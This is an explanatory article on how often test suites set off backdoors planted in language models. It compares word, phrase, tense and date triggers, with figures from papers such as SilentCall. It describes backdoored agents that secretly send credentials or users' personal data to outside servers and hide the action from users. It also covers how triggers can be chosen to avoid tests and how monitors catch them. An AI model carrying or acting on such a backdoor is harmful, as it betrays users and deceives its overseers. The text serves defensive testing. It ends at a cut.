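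When Lelle repeated the experiment on a model from a different family, the word "per" triggered the backdoor instead. The backdoor succeeded 90% of the time after phrases that began with a lower-case "per", compared with 5% after other phrases. Lelle always put the phrase at the start of the prompt, so the same words in the middle of a paragraph might have less effect. Even so, estimating the odds of accidental activation from the full citation would give a figure several orders of magnitude too low.

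### Four triggers compared on one model

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, compared triggers of different kinds while keeping the model and the method the same. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. They then sent it 288 requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, with and without the trigger. Another model judged whether each reply gave real help, and the results are averages over five runs:

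| Trigger | Harmful replies without the trigger | Harmful replies with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| "ek" | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| "here" | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" | 1.0% | 28.8% |

The unedited model gave harmful replies to 1.4% of the requests without a trigger. When the trigger was "cf" or "ek", the edited model stayed close to that rate on requests without the trigger. When the trigger was "here", the edited model complied with most requests whether or not Yin and colleagues added the word, so anyone who ran the benchmark would have noticed a problem.

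The 61.3% consists mostly of false firings, because the edit must have changed the model's behaviour on requests that didn't contain "here". If the backdoor had fired only when the word was present, about 93% of the StrongREJECT requests would have had to contain it. Yin and colleagues attribute the false firings to the word being too entangled with ordinary contexts.

Even "cf" and "ek" may be riskier for an attacker than their figures suggest. Their rates exceed the unedited model's by 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points, or about three and four requests out of 288. That could easily be noise, but if even the 0.9 points were real, false firings would far outnumber activations caused by chance occurrences of "cf". The experiment covers only one model, one editing method and one common word, so it doesn't show how rare a string must be to prevent false firings.

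### Trying triggers that researchers have published

A tester has almost no chance of using a long random string by accident. Realistically, such a string turns up in a test only if the tester has read about it and tries it on purpose. This works surprisingly well on research models because researchers often copy each other's triggers. Yoo and Kwak took "cf", "mn" and "bb" from earlier papers, and Yin and colleagues also chose "cf" because others had used it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reused the mock-Latin phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" in some experiments. The five backdoors in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) include ones triggered by "SUDO", the phrase "brutally Scottish" and ten copies of a rare punctuation mark.

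Trying 50 published triggers on 20 kinds of request would take only 1,000 inputs, but the tester has to pair each trigger with a request that can reveal the payload. For example, a backdoor that removes a model's refusals has no visible effect on the answer to a question about capital cities. Another backdoor in *From Poisoned to Aware* needs "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order, and its payload is to answer questions outside the one subject that the system prompt allows. Typing only "cf" before a harmful request would not reveal this backdoor.

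An attacker outside research has no reason to copy a published string, and a list of known triggers doesn't help detect a new one. Yin and colleagues similarly warn against filtering only a fixed set of known triggers. A list may detect slightly more if the backdoor has generalised beyond its exact trigger, as in Lelle's first experiment, where any RFC citation would probably have exposed it.

Testers looking for a single-word trigger can try the entire vocabulary rather than just a list. Kurita and colleagues did this with their own models, measuring how often each word changed the model's classification and comparing that with how common the word was. On film reviews and offensive posts, the triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. They stood out less clearly on spam emails, where the attack had worked less well. Kurita and colleagues expected more sophisticated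 triggers, such as combinations of words, to defeat the method. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, like that of Khilar's model, has 2.4 billion possible pairs, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical.

### Inserting the string at the time of use

Ordinary users won't type a rare string, so the attacker has to supply it each time, though not necessarily in the user's prompt. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a coding agent encounters the trigger "cf7731trigger" as a file name or as text inside a file during a harmless task. The experiments separately count the runs in which the agent came across the string, because the agent may never open the folder that contains it.

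Odd strings are also easier to detect. Input filters can look for text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as "cf" in the middle of a film review. Souly and colleagues caution that real data contains many anomalies, so these filters also flag harmless inputs. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary inputs, staff would have 10,000 false alarms to review. The problem is likely to be worst in code and security work, where file fingerprints, keys and unfamiliar abbreviations are normal.

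## Ordinary words, phrases and combinations of words as triggers

Backdoors that rely on ordinary users to activate them need triggers made of words that people already write, and some words are far more common than others. In one large collection of chatbot conversations, "the" appears more than 20,000 times as often as "isthmus".

### Word frequencies in chatbot conversations

Those figures come from Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, who counted 15 words in the English parts of three collections. WildChat contains real people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while language models wrote most of UltraChat and ChatAlpaca. For each word, Zhang and colleagues give the share of conversation rounds that contain it at least once. The last two columns below treat each round as one independent test input and use the WildChat rate:

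| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat | Chance in 1,000 inputs | Chance in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| explain | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| python | 0.96% | 1.4% | 3.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| proxy | 0.042% | 0.020% | 0.26% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| dormant | 0.057% | 0.020% | 0.19% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| penguin | 0.097% | 0.065% | 0.089% | 59% | over 99.9% |
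| axolotl | 0.0021% | 0.0024% | 0.0046% | 4% | 37% |
| petrichor | 0.0079% | 0% | 0.0042% | 4% | 34% |

About 1,550 inputs like those in WildChat would have a 95% chance of including the word "dormant" at least once. For "petrichor", which means the smell of rain on dry ground, it would take about 71,000 inputs. That is several times the size of the test suite in Anthropic's system card, excluding the automated audit.

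"Explain" is about equally common in all three collections, but words tied to particular subjects are not. "Dormant" is nearly ten times as common in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca, and "proxy" is almost 13 times as common. The chance of finding "dormant" in 1,000 inputs is 85% at WildChat's rate but 18% at ChatAlpaca's. A tester who takes a word's frequency from a single collection could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

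### From chat logs to test suites

Zhang and colleagues don't define what counts as a round, and a round may include the model's reply. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) count a user's request and the chatbot's response together as one turn. The word "the" appears in 99.5% of UltraChat rounds, which would be surprisingly high for users' messages alone.

In WildChat, the average user message has 296 tokens and the average reply has 441, so the model wrote about 60% of the text. If "dormant" were equally common in user messages and replies, it would appear in about 0.08% of user messages, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 user messages contains it would be 54%. The actual chance is probably between 54% and 85%, because replies often repeat words from the question.

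Length matters even more. Zhao and colleagues report that prompts in Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions that researchers often use for training and testing, average about 20 tokens. At WildChat's rate per token, the chance that at least one prompt of that length contains "dormant" would be only 5% in a set of 1,000 and 40% in a set of 10,000. Longer tests are more likely to include the word. If the sessions in Anthropic's automated audit averaged 20,000 tokens, which is a guess, about one in 20 would contain it, or roughly 200 of the 4,100. Some of those occurrences would be in the tested model's own replies, but each reply becomes part of the model's input for later turns.

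Chat logs also cover different subjects from benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of WildChat conversations and found that 62% asked for creative writing or other writing help, compared with 7% for coding and 6% for mathematical reasoning. A suite made up mostly of cybersecurity requests would probably contain "proxy" and "python" more often than WildChat does, and would hardly ever contain "petrichor".

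Even WildChat's harmful requests are a poor match for those in safety tests. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6% of the user messages, and 89% of those were sexual. The harmful requests in safety suites cover many more subjects, such as weapons, fraud and election interference.

Copied text also distorts the counts. Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) that they had found online. One of these, called "Narotica", appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. WildChat has about 1.4 million English turns, so if each copy was a separate English turn, the prompt would give every word in it a rate of at least 0.28%, which is higher than the rate for "dormant" in the whole collection. A word that is common only because of one popular prompt may be missing from a test suite of any size, or appear in hundreds of inputs if the testers used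 that prompt.

### Why several words together are rarer

A backdoor can require two or more words to appear in the same input. The combination can't be more common than its rarest word, and is usually much rarer. "Enzyme" appears in 0.21% of WildChat rounds and "inflation" in 0.25%. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in about one round in 194,000, and there would be a 5% chance that at least one of 10,000 inputs contained both.

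A fixed phrase is rarer still, because the words must be next to each other and in the right order. A test suite could contain both words of Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" many times without containing the phrase.

A trigger phrase in capital letters can seem rarer than it is, because the model may also respond to the phrase in lower case. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) examines phrases in capitals that trigger fingerprints, which are hidden responses that a developer plants to prove ownership of a model and which work much like harmless backdoors. The paper's test set for accidental activation includes the same phrases in lower case and inside ordinary text, as well as versions with one word replaced. If a model responds to the lower-case version, a tester estimating how common the trigger is should count every appearance of the phrase, in capitals or not.

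Multiplying the frequencies of two words gives the frequency of the pair only if the words occur independently, and words from the same subject don't. Suppose 30% of the rounds that mention "proxy" also mention "python", since both are common in questions about network programming. Multiplying the WildChat rates would put the pair in one round in 9,900, but the real rate would be one in 1,300. The chance that at least one of 1,000 inputs contains both words would be 54% rather than 10%.

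The error from multiplying the words' overall rates grows with each extra word. Suppose 1% of all inputs concern livestreaming, and "OBS" (a recording program) appears in 40% of those, "Twitch" (a streaming site) in 50% and "RTMP" (a method of sending video) in 10%. Suppose also that the three words never appear in other inputs and occur independently of each other in livestreaming inputs. Their overall rates are then 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.1%, which multiply to one in 50 million. The actual rate of all three appearing together is 1% × 40% × 50% × 10%, or one in 5,000. The first figure is too low by a factor of 10,000 because it includes the 1% rate for livestreaming three times instead of once.

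Linguists have measured a similar effect for repetitions of a single word. According to *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020), Kenneth Church found that if a topical word appears in a text with probability p, it appears twice with a probability of about p/2, whereas independence would predict p². For a topical word as common as "dormant", Church's finding implies two appearances in about one text in 1,000, compared with about one in 270,000 under independence. A trigger that requires a topical word twice is therefore about half as common as one that requires it once.

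### Keyword combinations tested on general questions

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) tests backdoors that require one to five keywords. The models are assistants that can use tools, and when triggered, they look up the user's stored personal details and send them to an outside server. The keywords come from livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and courses on AI. One trigger is the drug name "donepezil", and another is "memory" together with "care". The words can appear anywhere in the user's question.

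Zhang and Pei sent each model 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general questions from Alpaca. The ranges below cover three models, and the last column gives the chance that 1,000 similar general questions would activate the backdoor at least once:

| Keywords required | Attack success rate | Firings on general questions | Chance of a firing in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% | over 99.9% |
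| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% | 86–95% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 63–86% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 63% |

Requiring more words reduced false firings by a factor of about ten, to 0.1%, which is still high for a large test suite. A tester who asks 10,000 general questions could expect about ten firings even from a five-word backdoor. Five specialised words would almost never appear together by chance in such short questions, so the tester is far more likely to activate this backdoor through a false firing than by using all five keywords.

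It is less clear why the one-word backdoors fired. Zhang and Pei call these firings false positives, but don't report whether any of the 5,000 questions contained a keyword. They also use "false activations" for when people outside the intended group set off the backdoor, which could include someone who happens to type the keyword. If the questions did contain keywords, some of the 0.8–1.2% would be correct responses to the trigger.

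Chance appearances of the keywords are unlikely to explain more than a small part of the firings. Zhang and Pei made ten one-word triggers for each subject, so one model may have responded to ten different words. "Enzyme" appears in 0.16% of ChatAlpaca rounds, and ten equally common words would appear in at most 1.6%. But those rounds probably include replies, which make up about three quarters of the text in Alpaca. Counting only the questions would lower the figure to about 0.4%, and words like "donepezil" and "backprop" must be much rarer than "enzyme". Searching the 5,000 questions for the keywords would settle the matter.

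Questions about the keywords' fields would almost certainly activate the backdoors more often, although Zhang and Pei don't report testing this with innocent questions. Their keywords are more than ten times as common in documents on the subject as on the general web, and they chose words that often occur together. If one in five questions about livestreaming mentioned both "OBS" and "Twitch", which is a guess, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 15 such questions contained both words.

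Near misses, such as a livestreamer mentioning OBS but not Twitch, would also be more common in these fields, and the published rates don't measure how often one of the two keywords is enough to activate the backdoor. So a false firing rate measured on general questions is a poor guide to how the model would behave with streamers or carers, who are most likely to use a specialised assistant.

The payload is a tool call, so it can't appear in a benchmark that gives the model no tools. Even when the model has tools, the tester would also need to check the tool logs, because the call leaves almost no sign in the reply that the user sees. A reader of the logs could notice the unexplained request to an outside server, but someone who scored only the answers would probably miss all ten firings.

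### An earlier design with two words in different places

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argued that requiring several trigger words would make normal users less likely to activate a backdoor by accident. They put one word in the instruction and another in the text the model had to process. In one experiment, the model sorted messages into six emotions. If the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly", the model was supposed to answer "joy" whatever the message said.

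In the best-known result, from Meta's early open model LLaMA-7B, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, with a false triggered rate of at most 2.06%. Huang and colleagues measured that rate only on near misses, which contained one of the trigger words or had a word in the wrong place, so it doesn't show how often the backdoor fired on ordinary inputs. They also counted every wrong answer of "joy", including ordinary mistakes. A model without a backdoor gave that wrong answer to between 2.2% and 3.0% of the same inputs, so the 2.06% is not evidence of false firings.

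Other versions of the backdoor responded to part of the trigger much more often. When Huang and colleagues used a third as much poisoned data, the word in the message alone produced "joy" 17% of the time on the same model. On a larger model, LLaMA-30B, that word alone did so 39% of the time, while the full trigger worked only 51% of the time. Requiring a second word does little to prevent accidental activation if the first word works nearly as well alone.

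In experiments with images, the trigger was a red patch in the picture together with the word "perhaps" in the question. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but "perhaps" alone sometimes did so on more than 60% of inputs. A tester could easily activate such a backdoor even if none of the test images had a red patch, so the odds would depend mainly on how often "perhaps" appears in the test questions.

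The model may also learn a looser rule than intended about where the words must appear. In early versions, the backdoor still fired when both words were in the same part of the prompt, even though the training data contained no such examples. Huang and colleagues had to train the model specifically to ignore the words in that case. Without that training, a tester's chance of activating the backdoor by accident depends on how often both words appear anywhere in the prompt.

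Where the rule does hold, a benchmark's structure matters more than its size. Many benchmarks use one instruction for thousands of questions. If that instruction contains "instantly", every question with "frankly" in the text meets the full condition, and if it doesn't, none can.

### Rare grammatical forms

A trigger can also be a grammatical form. Schram (2024), in *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models*, used the future perfect continuous as its trigger, as in "I will have been writing my thesis". The words can all be ordinary, so a list of suspicious words wouldn't help a tester find it. In a small model that sorts messages by emotion, the backdoor worked on 95.8% of sentences in this tense when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and on all of them at 1%.

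Schram chose the tense because it is rare but didn't measure how rare. A tester could start by counting "will have been", which Schram notes is always part of the tense. But the count would also include sentences such as "the work will have been completed by Friday", which are in a different tense. The experiments don't show whether the backdoor responds to the tense itself or just to those three words. If the words are enough, contracts and project plans could activate it.

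The same search would miss many questions, because English questions put the subject after "will". A school arithmetic problem might ask, "By then, how long will Maria have been saving for a bicycle?" If one prompt in 5,000 used the tense in some form, which is a guess, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent prompts included it. A benchmark with many problems about ages and durations might include it dozens of times, while a chemistry benchmark might not include it at all.

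In a second experiment, Schram trained Llama 2, another open model from Meta, to translate English into four languages but to refuse requests for Italian. The trigger, a verb tense, was supposed to lift the ban. With the largest amount of poisoned data, it did so 76.8% of the time, but the model also refused only about 20% of requests for Italian without the trigger. Anyone who tried a few Italian translations would have noticed that the ban was failing, although they would have had no reason to suspect a verb tense.

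### The trade-off between reach and exposure

Two results suggest that extremely common words make poor triggers. The backdoor in *Poisoning the Genome* failed, and the one that Yin and colleagues built around "here" was conspicuous. Among less common words and phrases, a more common trigger reaches more users but is also more likely to appear in tests. If a noticeable share of users would write a phrase unprompted, a large and varied test suite probably contains it.

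The trade-off is weaker if the attacker needs to reach only a small share of users, because real use involves far more inputs than any test. At its WildChat rate, "petrichor" would appear about 42,000 times in a billion rounds, yet 10,000 similar test inputs would have a 66% chance of missing it. A longer suite would help, but 71,000 inputs is already a lot for a single word, and many phrases are rarer.

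An attacker targeting one group of users can also choose words that the group uses constantly and testers rarely use. "OBS" and "Twitch" may appear in a large share of a streamer's questions but in none of a safety suite's. The attacker may be able to check some published tests for these words in advance. Adding a few hundred real questions from each profession or hobby the model is meant to serve would probably bring more of these combinations into the tests than adding thousands of general Alpaca prompts.

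## Dates as triggers

A language model has no clock, so it can respond to the date only if its input contains the date or a clue to it. The software that runs the test usually adds this information, and it tends to add the same date to every question. As a result, a date trigger usually appears in all of a test's inputs or in none of them, while a word like "petrichor" turns up in a few inputs out of 100,000.

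### How a model learns the date

Companies that run chatbots often state the date in the system prompt. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of what the company's apps tell Claude at the start of every conversation. The current version omits that example but still says that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which other software uses to access the model. A test run through the API may therefore contain no date, even if every conversation in the app does.

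OpenAI adds the current date to GPT-5's prompt on its own servers. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API without supplying it and got the right answer. With a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same answer in French.

Open models usually come with a chat template, code that turns the user's messages into the exact text the model reads. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 includes a system message with the line "Today Date: 23 July 2024". One version of the Llama template takes this date from the computer's clock, but uses 26 July 2024 if the software running it has no clock function. Two testers who ask the same model the same questions can therefore give it dates that are years apart without choosing to.

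Some tests include the current date. *τ²-Bench* (2025) tests customer-service agents in three invented businesses. The airline's written policy gives the current date as 15 May 2024, the telecom company's gives it as 25 February 2025, and the retailer's doesn't include one. A model that can run commands can also get the date from the operating system or infer it from file timestamps, logs and emails.

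Even without any of these, a model may assume a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this by having models complete lines such as "Current month: May. Current day: Sunday. Current year:". An assumed year might conceivably trigger a backdoor, but a tester can't count on that.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, checked eleven widely used packages for running benchmarks and found that none of them fixes the date by default. The table adds τ²-Bench for comparison:

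| Test software | Date in the prompt |
|---|---|
| HELM, lighteval, OpenCompass, EvalPlus, BigCodeBench | The day of the run, if the model's template reads the clock |
| lm-evaluation-harness, Open LLM Leaderboard v2, AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-Math | The same, but only if the tester turns the template on |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, OpenAI simple-evals | Whatever the provider's server adds |
| τ²-Bench, airline tasks | 15 May 2024 |
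| τ²-Bench, telecom tasks | 25 February 2025 |
| τ²-Bench, retail tasks | None in the policy |

The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's models are exceptions within the first two rows, because they insert a date only if the tester supplies no system prompt. Adding a one-line system prompt to a benchmark can therefore remove the date from every prompt in it.

Testers rarely record the date given to the model. None of the eleven packages stores it as a field in its results, and only four can save the full prompt that contained it. Zahran and colleagues also looked at 16 published papers that used models with clock-reading templates. Thirteen named the graphics processor, but none gave the date. Someone who later suspects a date trigger may be unable to find out whether past tests included a date that would activate it.

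### Why more inputs at the same date barely help

Suppose a backdoor activates whenever the prompt gives the year as 2026, and the test software fills in each prompt's date from the system clock. If a tester runs 10,000 questions on 31 December 2025, none will activate the backdoor, and running another 100,000 that day would not change this. The same questions run a day later would all activate it.

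This is the most extreme form of clustering, and 10,000 inputs at one date count as a single input.

The alternative is to spread the same number of inputs over many dates. The table below assumes that the tester picks dates at random from a 20-year range that includes the trigger, and that the backdoor fires whenever the date is right. It gives the chance of activating the backdoor at least once:

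| Test plan | Trigger is one year | Trigger is one month | Trigger is one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inputs at one date | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 100 inputs at each of 100 dates | 99.4% | 34% | 1.4% |
| One input at each of 10,000 dates | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 75% |

All three plans have the same expected number of triggered inputs, which is 500 for a trigger that lasts a year. With a single date, the tester has a 5% chance of getting 10,000 triggered inputs and a 95% chance of getting none. With 100 dates, the tester will almost certainly get at least 100 triggered inputs.

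Random dates are also inefficient because they repeat some years and may miss others. Twenty inputs, one dated in each year, are certain to include a trigger that lasts a whole year. If each input gets a different date, 7,305 inputs cover every day of the 20 years, and many benchmarks contain more inputs than that.

A real test suite falls somewhere between these plans, because its parts may contain different dates. But a suite usually has far fewer dates than inputs. All 114 telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* share one date, so together they give a date trigger only one chance to appear.

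### SilentCall, a backdoor triggered by the year 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a date backdoor in two small open Qwen3 models (4 billion and 8 billion parameters). The models help with software work by running commands on the user's computer. When the system message gives a date in 2026, they run the command the user needs and also one that sends the machine's stored credentials to an outside server.

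The team trained three backdoored versions of each model, along with a clean version that saw the same conversations without the poisoned copies. They then gave every version 1,000 new requests dated 2026 and the same 1,000 requests with earlier dates. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and later raised the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely. The ranges cover the three backdoored versions:

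| Model | Fired, 2026 date, greedy | Fired, earlier date, greedy | Fired, earlier date, temperature 1.5 | Fired, earlier date, temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, backdoored | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% | 1.0–2.0% | 2.1–3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, backdoored | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% | 1.9–2.5% | 3.8–4.1% |
| Both sizes, clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With greedy decoding, no reply to the user mentioned the extra command. The original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the backdoored models had learned from their training examples not to mention it. For a tester who reads only replies, d, the chance of noticing that the backdoor fired, is therefore close to zero, and even testing with the right date would reveal nothing. The extra command is also easy to overlook in a list of actions, because it came together with the requested one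 in 95–97% of cases.

### Activating SilentCall at the wrong date

When a suite states the wrong date, ε is zero and only false firings can activate the backdoor. SilentCall's false firing rate was 0.3% on software requests to a model that could run commands. At that rate, 1,000 similar requests with an ordinary date have a 95% chance of activating it at least once. A quiz about capital cities would probably activate it much less often.

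Raising the temperature reduces the number of requests needed to make a backdoor fire by accident. Even the version least prone to false firing fired in 2.06% of attempts at temperature 2.0, so about 145 requests would give a 95% chance of at least one firing. The clean models never produced the payload in 12,000 attempts at the two highest temperatures. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging any model that produces the payload in more than 0.5% of 3,000 attempts at temperature 2.0. This test would have caught all six backdoored versions and neither clean model.

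The team's earlier work suggests that high temperatures may not always help. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a similar backdoor, with the date stated in a line such as "Today is 2026-01-01." The backdoor fired on an average of 99.6% of triggered requests and 0.7% of others across 21 temperatures. But the false firings clustered at low temperatures and peaked at 2.2% at temperature 0.1. The test set came from only 100 questions, so that peak may reflect a handful of firings. Until someone explains why the results differ, testing at several temperatures seems sensible.

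A tester also has to recognise the payload. The SilentCall experiments searched for the payload's known text, which a real tester wouldn't have. The paper's monitor is more realistic because it inspects each command before it runs. A small classifier flagged every malicious command but also 16.35% of legitimate ones. When a second model read the conversation to check the most serious flags, false alarms fell to 1.73% and the monitor still caught every malicious command.

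At that rate, 10,000 test commands with an ordinary date would produce roughly 170 false alarms. A backdoor with a false firing rate of 0.3% would add about 30 real ones. A person could review 200 commands in a day. But all the malicious commands were identical, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises this payload in many different conversations. The team also did not try the monitor on the output of the high-temperature tests.

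Another method measures how far the model's weights have moved from those of the original, rather than testing its behaviour. The largest shift in the backdoored models was 2.2 times the largest shift in the clean version at the smaller model size, and 1.5 times at the larger. The comparison requires a clean model trained in the same way, which an outside tester would struggle to produce if the publisher misreported how it trained the suspect model.

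The false firing rate also depends on the balance of the training data. In another 161 training runs on the smaller model, the team varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and the model learned the backdoor in 63 of them. The backdoor fired on at most 2% of requests with earlier dates in 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. With the fewest clean examples, the median false firing rate was 94%, so almost any test with a command line would activate such a backdoor within the first few requests.

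Testers can't rely on attackers making that mistake. A publisher can check the false firing rate before release, and an outsider will normally add a few examples to a much larger clean set. However, the experiments counted only clean examples of the same kind, with a date in the system message.

### Why 18 benchmarks missed it

Pallakonda and colleagues tested every version on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, common sense, tool use and safety. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 points of the original on average. The smaller backdoored models scored 5.9 to 6.6 points below their original, but the clean version dropped even further, so the extra training alone explains the drop.

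The team checked whether the four benchmarks that measure safety or factual accuracy could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the plain backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% and the clean one 55.3%. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, the backdoored models did better than the clean ones at both sizes. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, didn't distinguish them either.

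The only large gap was on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, where the larger backdoored model scored 84.6% and the clean one 92.3%. The gap at the smaller size was under two points. The team had only one clean model of each size, so they couldn't rule out that the larger gap came from random variation between training runs.

The paper argues that the benchmarks missed the backdoor because they measure average behaviour, and the backdoor changes behaviour only under its trigger. This is correct but incomplete, because the benchmarks could have missed it for several separate reasons. The paper doesn't report what date, if any, the benchmark prompts stated. If none stated a date in 2026, ε was zero, and no number of questions could have triggered the backdoor.

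Stating 2026 in every prompt might not have exposed the backdoor either, because the payload is a tool call, like the data leak in Zhang and Pei's experiments, and most of the 18 benchmarks give the model no command line to run it in. A tester would have had to change the date, provide a command line and read the log.

One of the 18, *τ²-Bench*, does contain the trigger year, but not as the current date, which its policy gives as February 2025. Its telecom records include a payment card that expires in December 2026 and phone contracts that end on the last day of that year. A backdoor that responded to "2026" anywhere in the conversation could fire on dozens of these tasks, but the scores can't show whether SilentCall did.

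The team acknowledges that its evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, one payload and one trigger. The clean examples had dates in 2018, 2020 and 2022 to 2025, the triggered ones all had dates in 2026, and the team tested no later year. The models may therefore have learned to activate the backdoor for any date from 2026 onwards, or only when they see "2026". If they respond only to "2026", the backdoor would stop activating on 1 January 2027, and a tester who tried only 2030 would miss it.

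### Testing across dates

Testing every year is therefore safer than picking one far-off date, and it takes few inputs for a backdoor as reliable as SilentCall. One coding request dated in each month of the next ten years makes 120 inputs. If the trigger covers any one of those years, 12 of the inputs would meet it, and at a 99.6% success rate the backdoor would almost certainly fire on at least one.

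Much larger sweeps are feasible too. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dates throughout 2024, with 365 runs for each model and dataset. The paper studied the reliability of benchmarks, not backdoors, but a tester looking for a backdoor could use the same method with far fewer questions per date.

Their results also show that a tester can't look for date backdoors in the scores, because the date affects the scores even of models with no known planted backdoor. Changing only the date moved these models' accuracy by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on school mathematics, with no consistent pattern in which dates helped. Zahran and colleagues found that changing from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 typically switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, although the switches mostly cancelled out in the average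 score. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%.

Safety results also shift with the date. On one small Llama model, switching to another plausible date made between 15% and 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail. A harmful reply at one date and a refusal at another are therefore only weak evidence of a backdoor. A tester would need to see the same unusual behaviour across many requests at the suspect dates and hardly ever at others. SilentCall's extra command would show this pattern in a log.

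Very distant dates can also disrupt a model's answers. When Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates in any year, they found one in the year 3846 that cut a Llama model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 36.5 points. They trace most of the Llama losses to refusals the date provoked. Testing only dates when people might use the model should produce fewer such distractions.

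Testers can't always control the date a model sees. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. When asked for the date, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave that one, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, which OpenAI's servers had inserted into the prompt. An outside tester of such a model can't be sure which of the two dates a backdoor would respond to. OpenAI could change the inserted date, and anyone can change it for an open model by editing the chat template.

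Testers can't activate some time-related triggers just by changing the stated date. Pallakonda and colleagues mention earlier backdoors, by Sara Price and colleagues, that respond to news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Writing "2027" in the system prompt doesn't supply a headline from that year, and neither do old benchmarks, which predate the events. Tests would have to include recent news and be updated over time.

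The format of the date may also matter. "Today is 2026-01-01", "Today Date: 01 Jan 2026" and a file timestamp give the same information in different tokens, so a sweep that uses a single format could miss a backdoor tied to another. Alternating between three or four formats adds little work. SilentCall's date was always in the system message, so the experiments don't show whether the backdoor would respond to a date that the model looked up itself.

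Testing for date triggers also conflicts with good benchmarking practice. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing, logging and reporting the date, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing it where possible and otherwise fixing and reporting it. Both approaches would make scores easier to reproduce. But a suite fixed at one date can activate a date trigger only if that date sets it off, however often testers rerun the suite. A developer can avoid the conflict by fixing the date for published scores and running a small separate set of tests across many dates, with a person or an automated system checking the model's actions.

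### Future dates and later retesting

If a backdoor is set to trigger in a future year, tests that take their date from the system clock won't activate it before then. This makes a date unusually good at getting a backdoor through release testing, though the backdoor is unusually likely to be exposed afterwards. Once that year arrives, the trigger rate in any test suite that reads the clock can jump from zero to 100%, even if the tests haven't changed.

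People rerun tests on old models, often to compare them with newer ones. Zahran and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments in 2026 on models released in 2024 and 2025. If one of those models had contained a backdoor triggered by dates in 2026, an ordinary run with the current date would have met the trigger condition on every question.

A later test may still fail to reveal the backdoor. The package may fix the date, or the template may fall back on an old one. The tester may rerun only question-and-answer benchmarks where the payload cannot appear. If the backdoor does lower a score, the tester may attribute the drop to ordinary date effects. A company may also withdraw a hosted model before the trigger year arrives, though copies of an open model can stay in use indefinitely.

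Retesting also comes late, because the trigger date arrives for users and tests on the same day. In any product that gives the model the current date, δ jumps along with ε, and the backdoor can fire for every user at once. If a developer retests on the first of each month, a backdoor set for mid-month could run for about two weeks before the next test. Testing with future dates before release could activate the same backdoor before it can harm users.

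## Topics, people and languages as triggers

A backdoor triggered by references to Joe Biden could activate on both "What did Joe Biden do about drug prices?" and "Write a toast for the 46th US president", though the two prompts have almost no words in common. A search of the test suite for "Biden" would find only the first. The chance that tests activate such a backdoor by accident depends on which subjects they cover, which is hard to judge from the number of tests.

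### Virtual Prompt Injection

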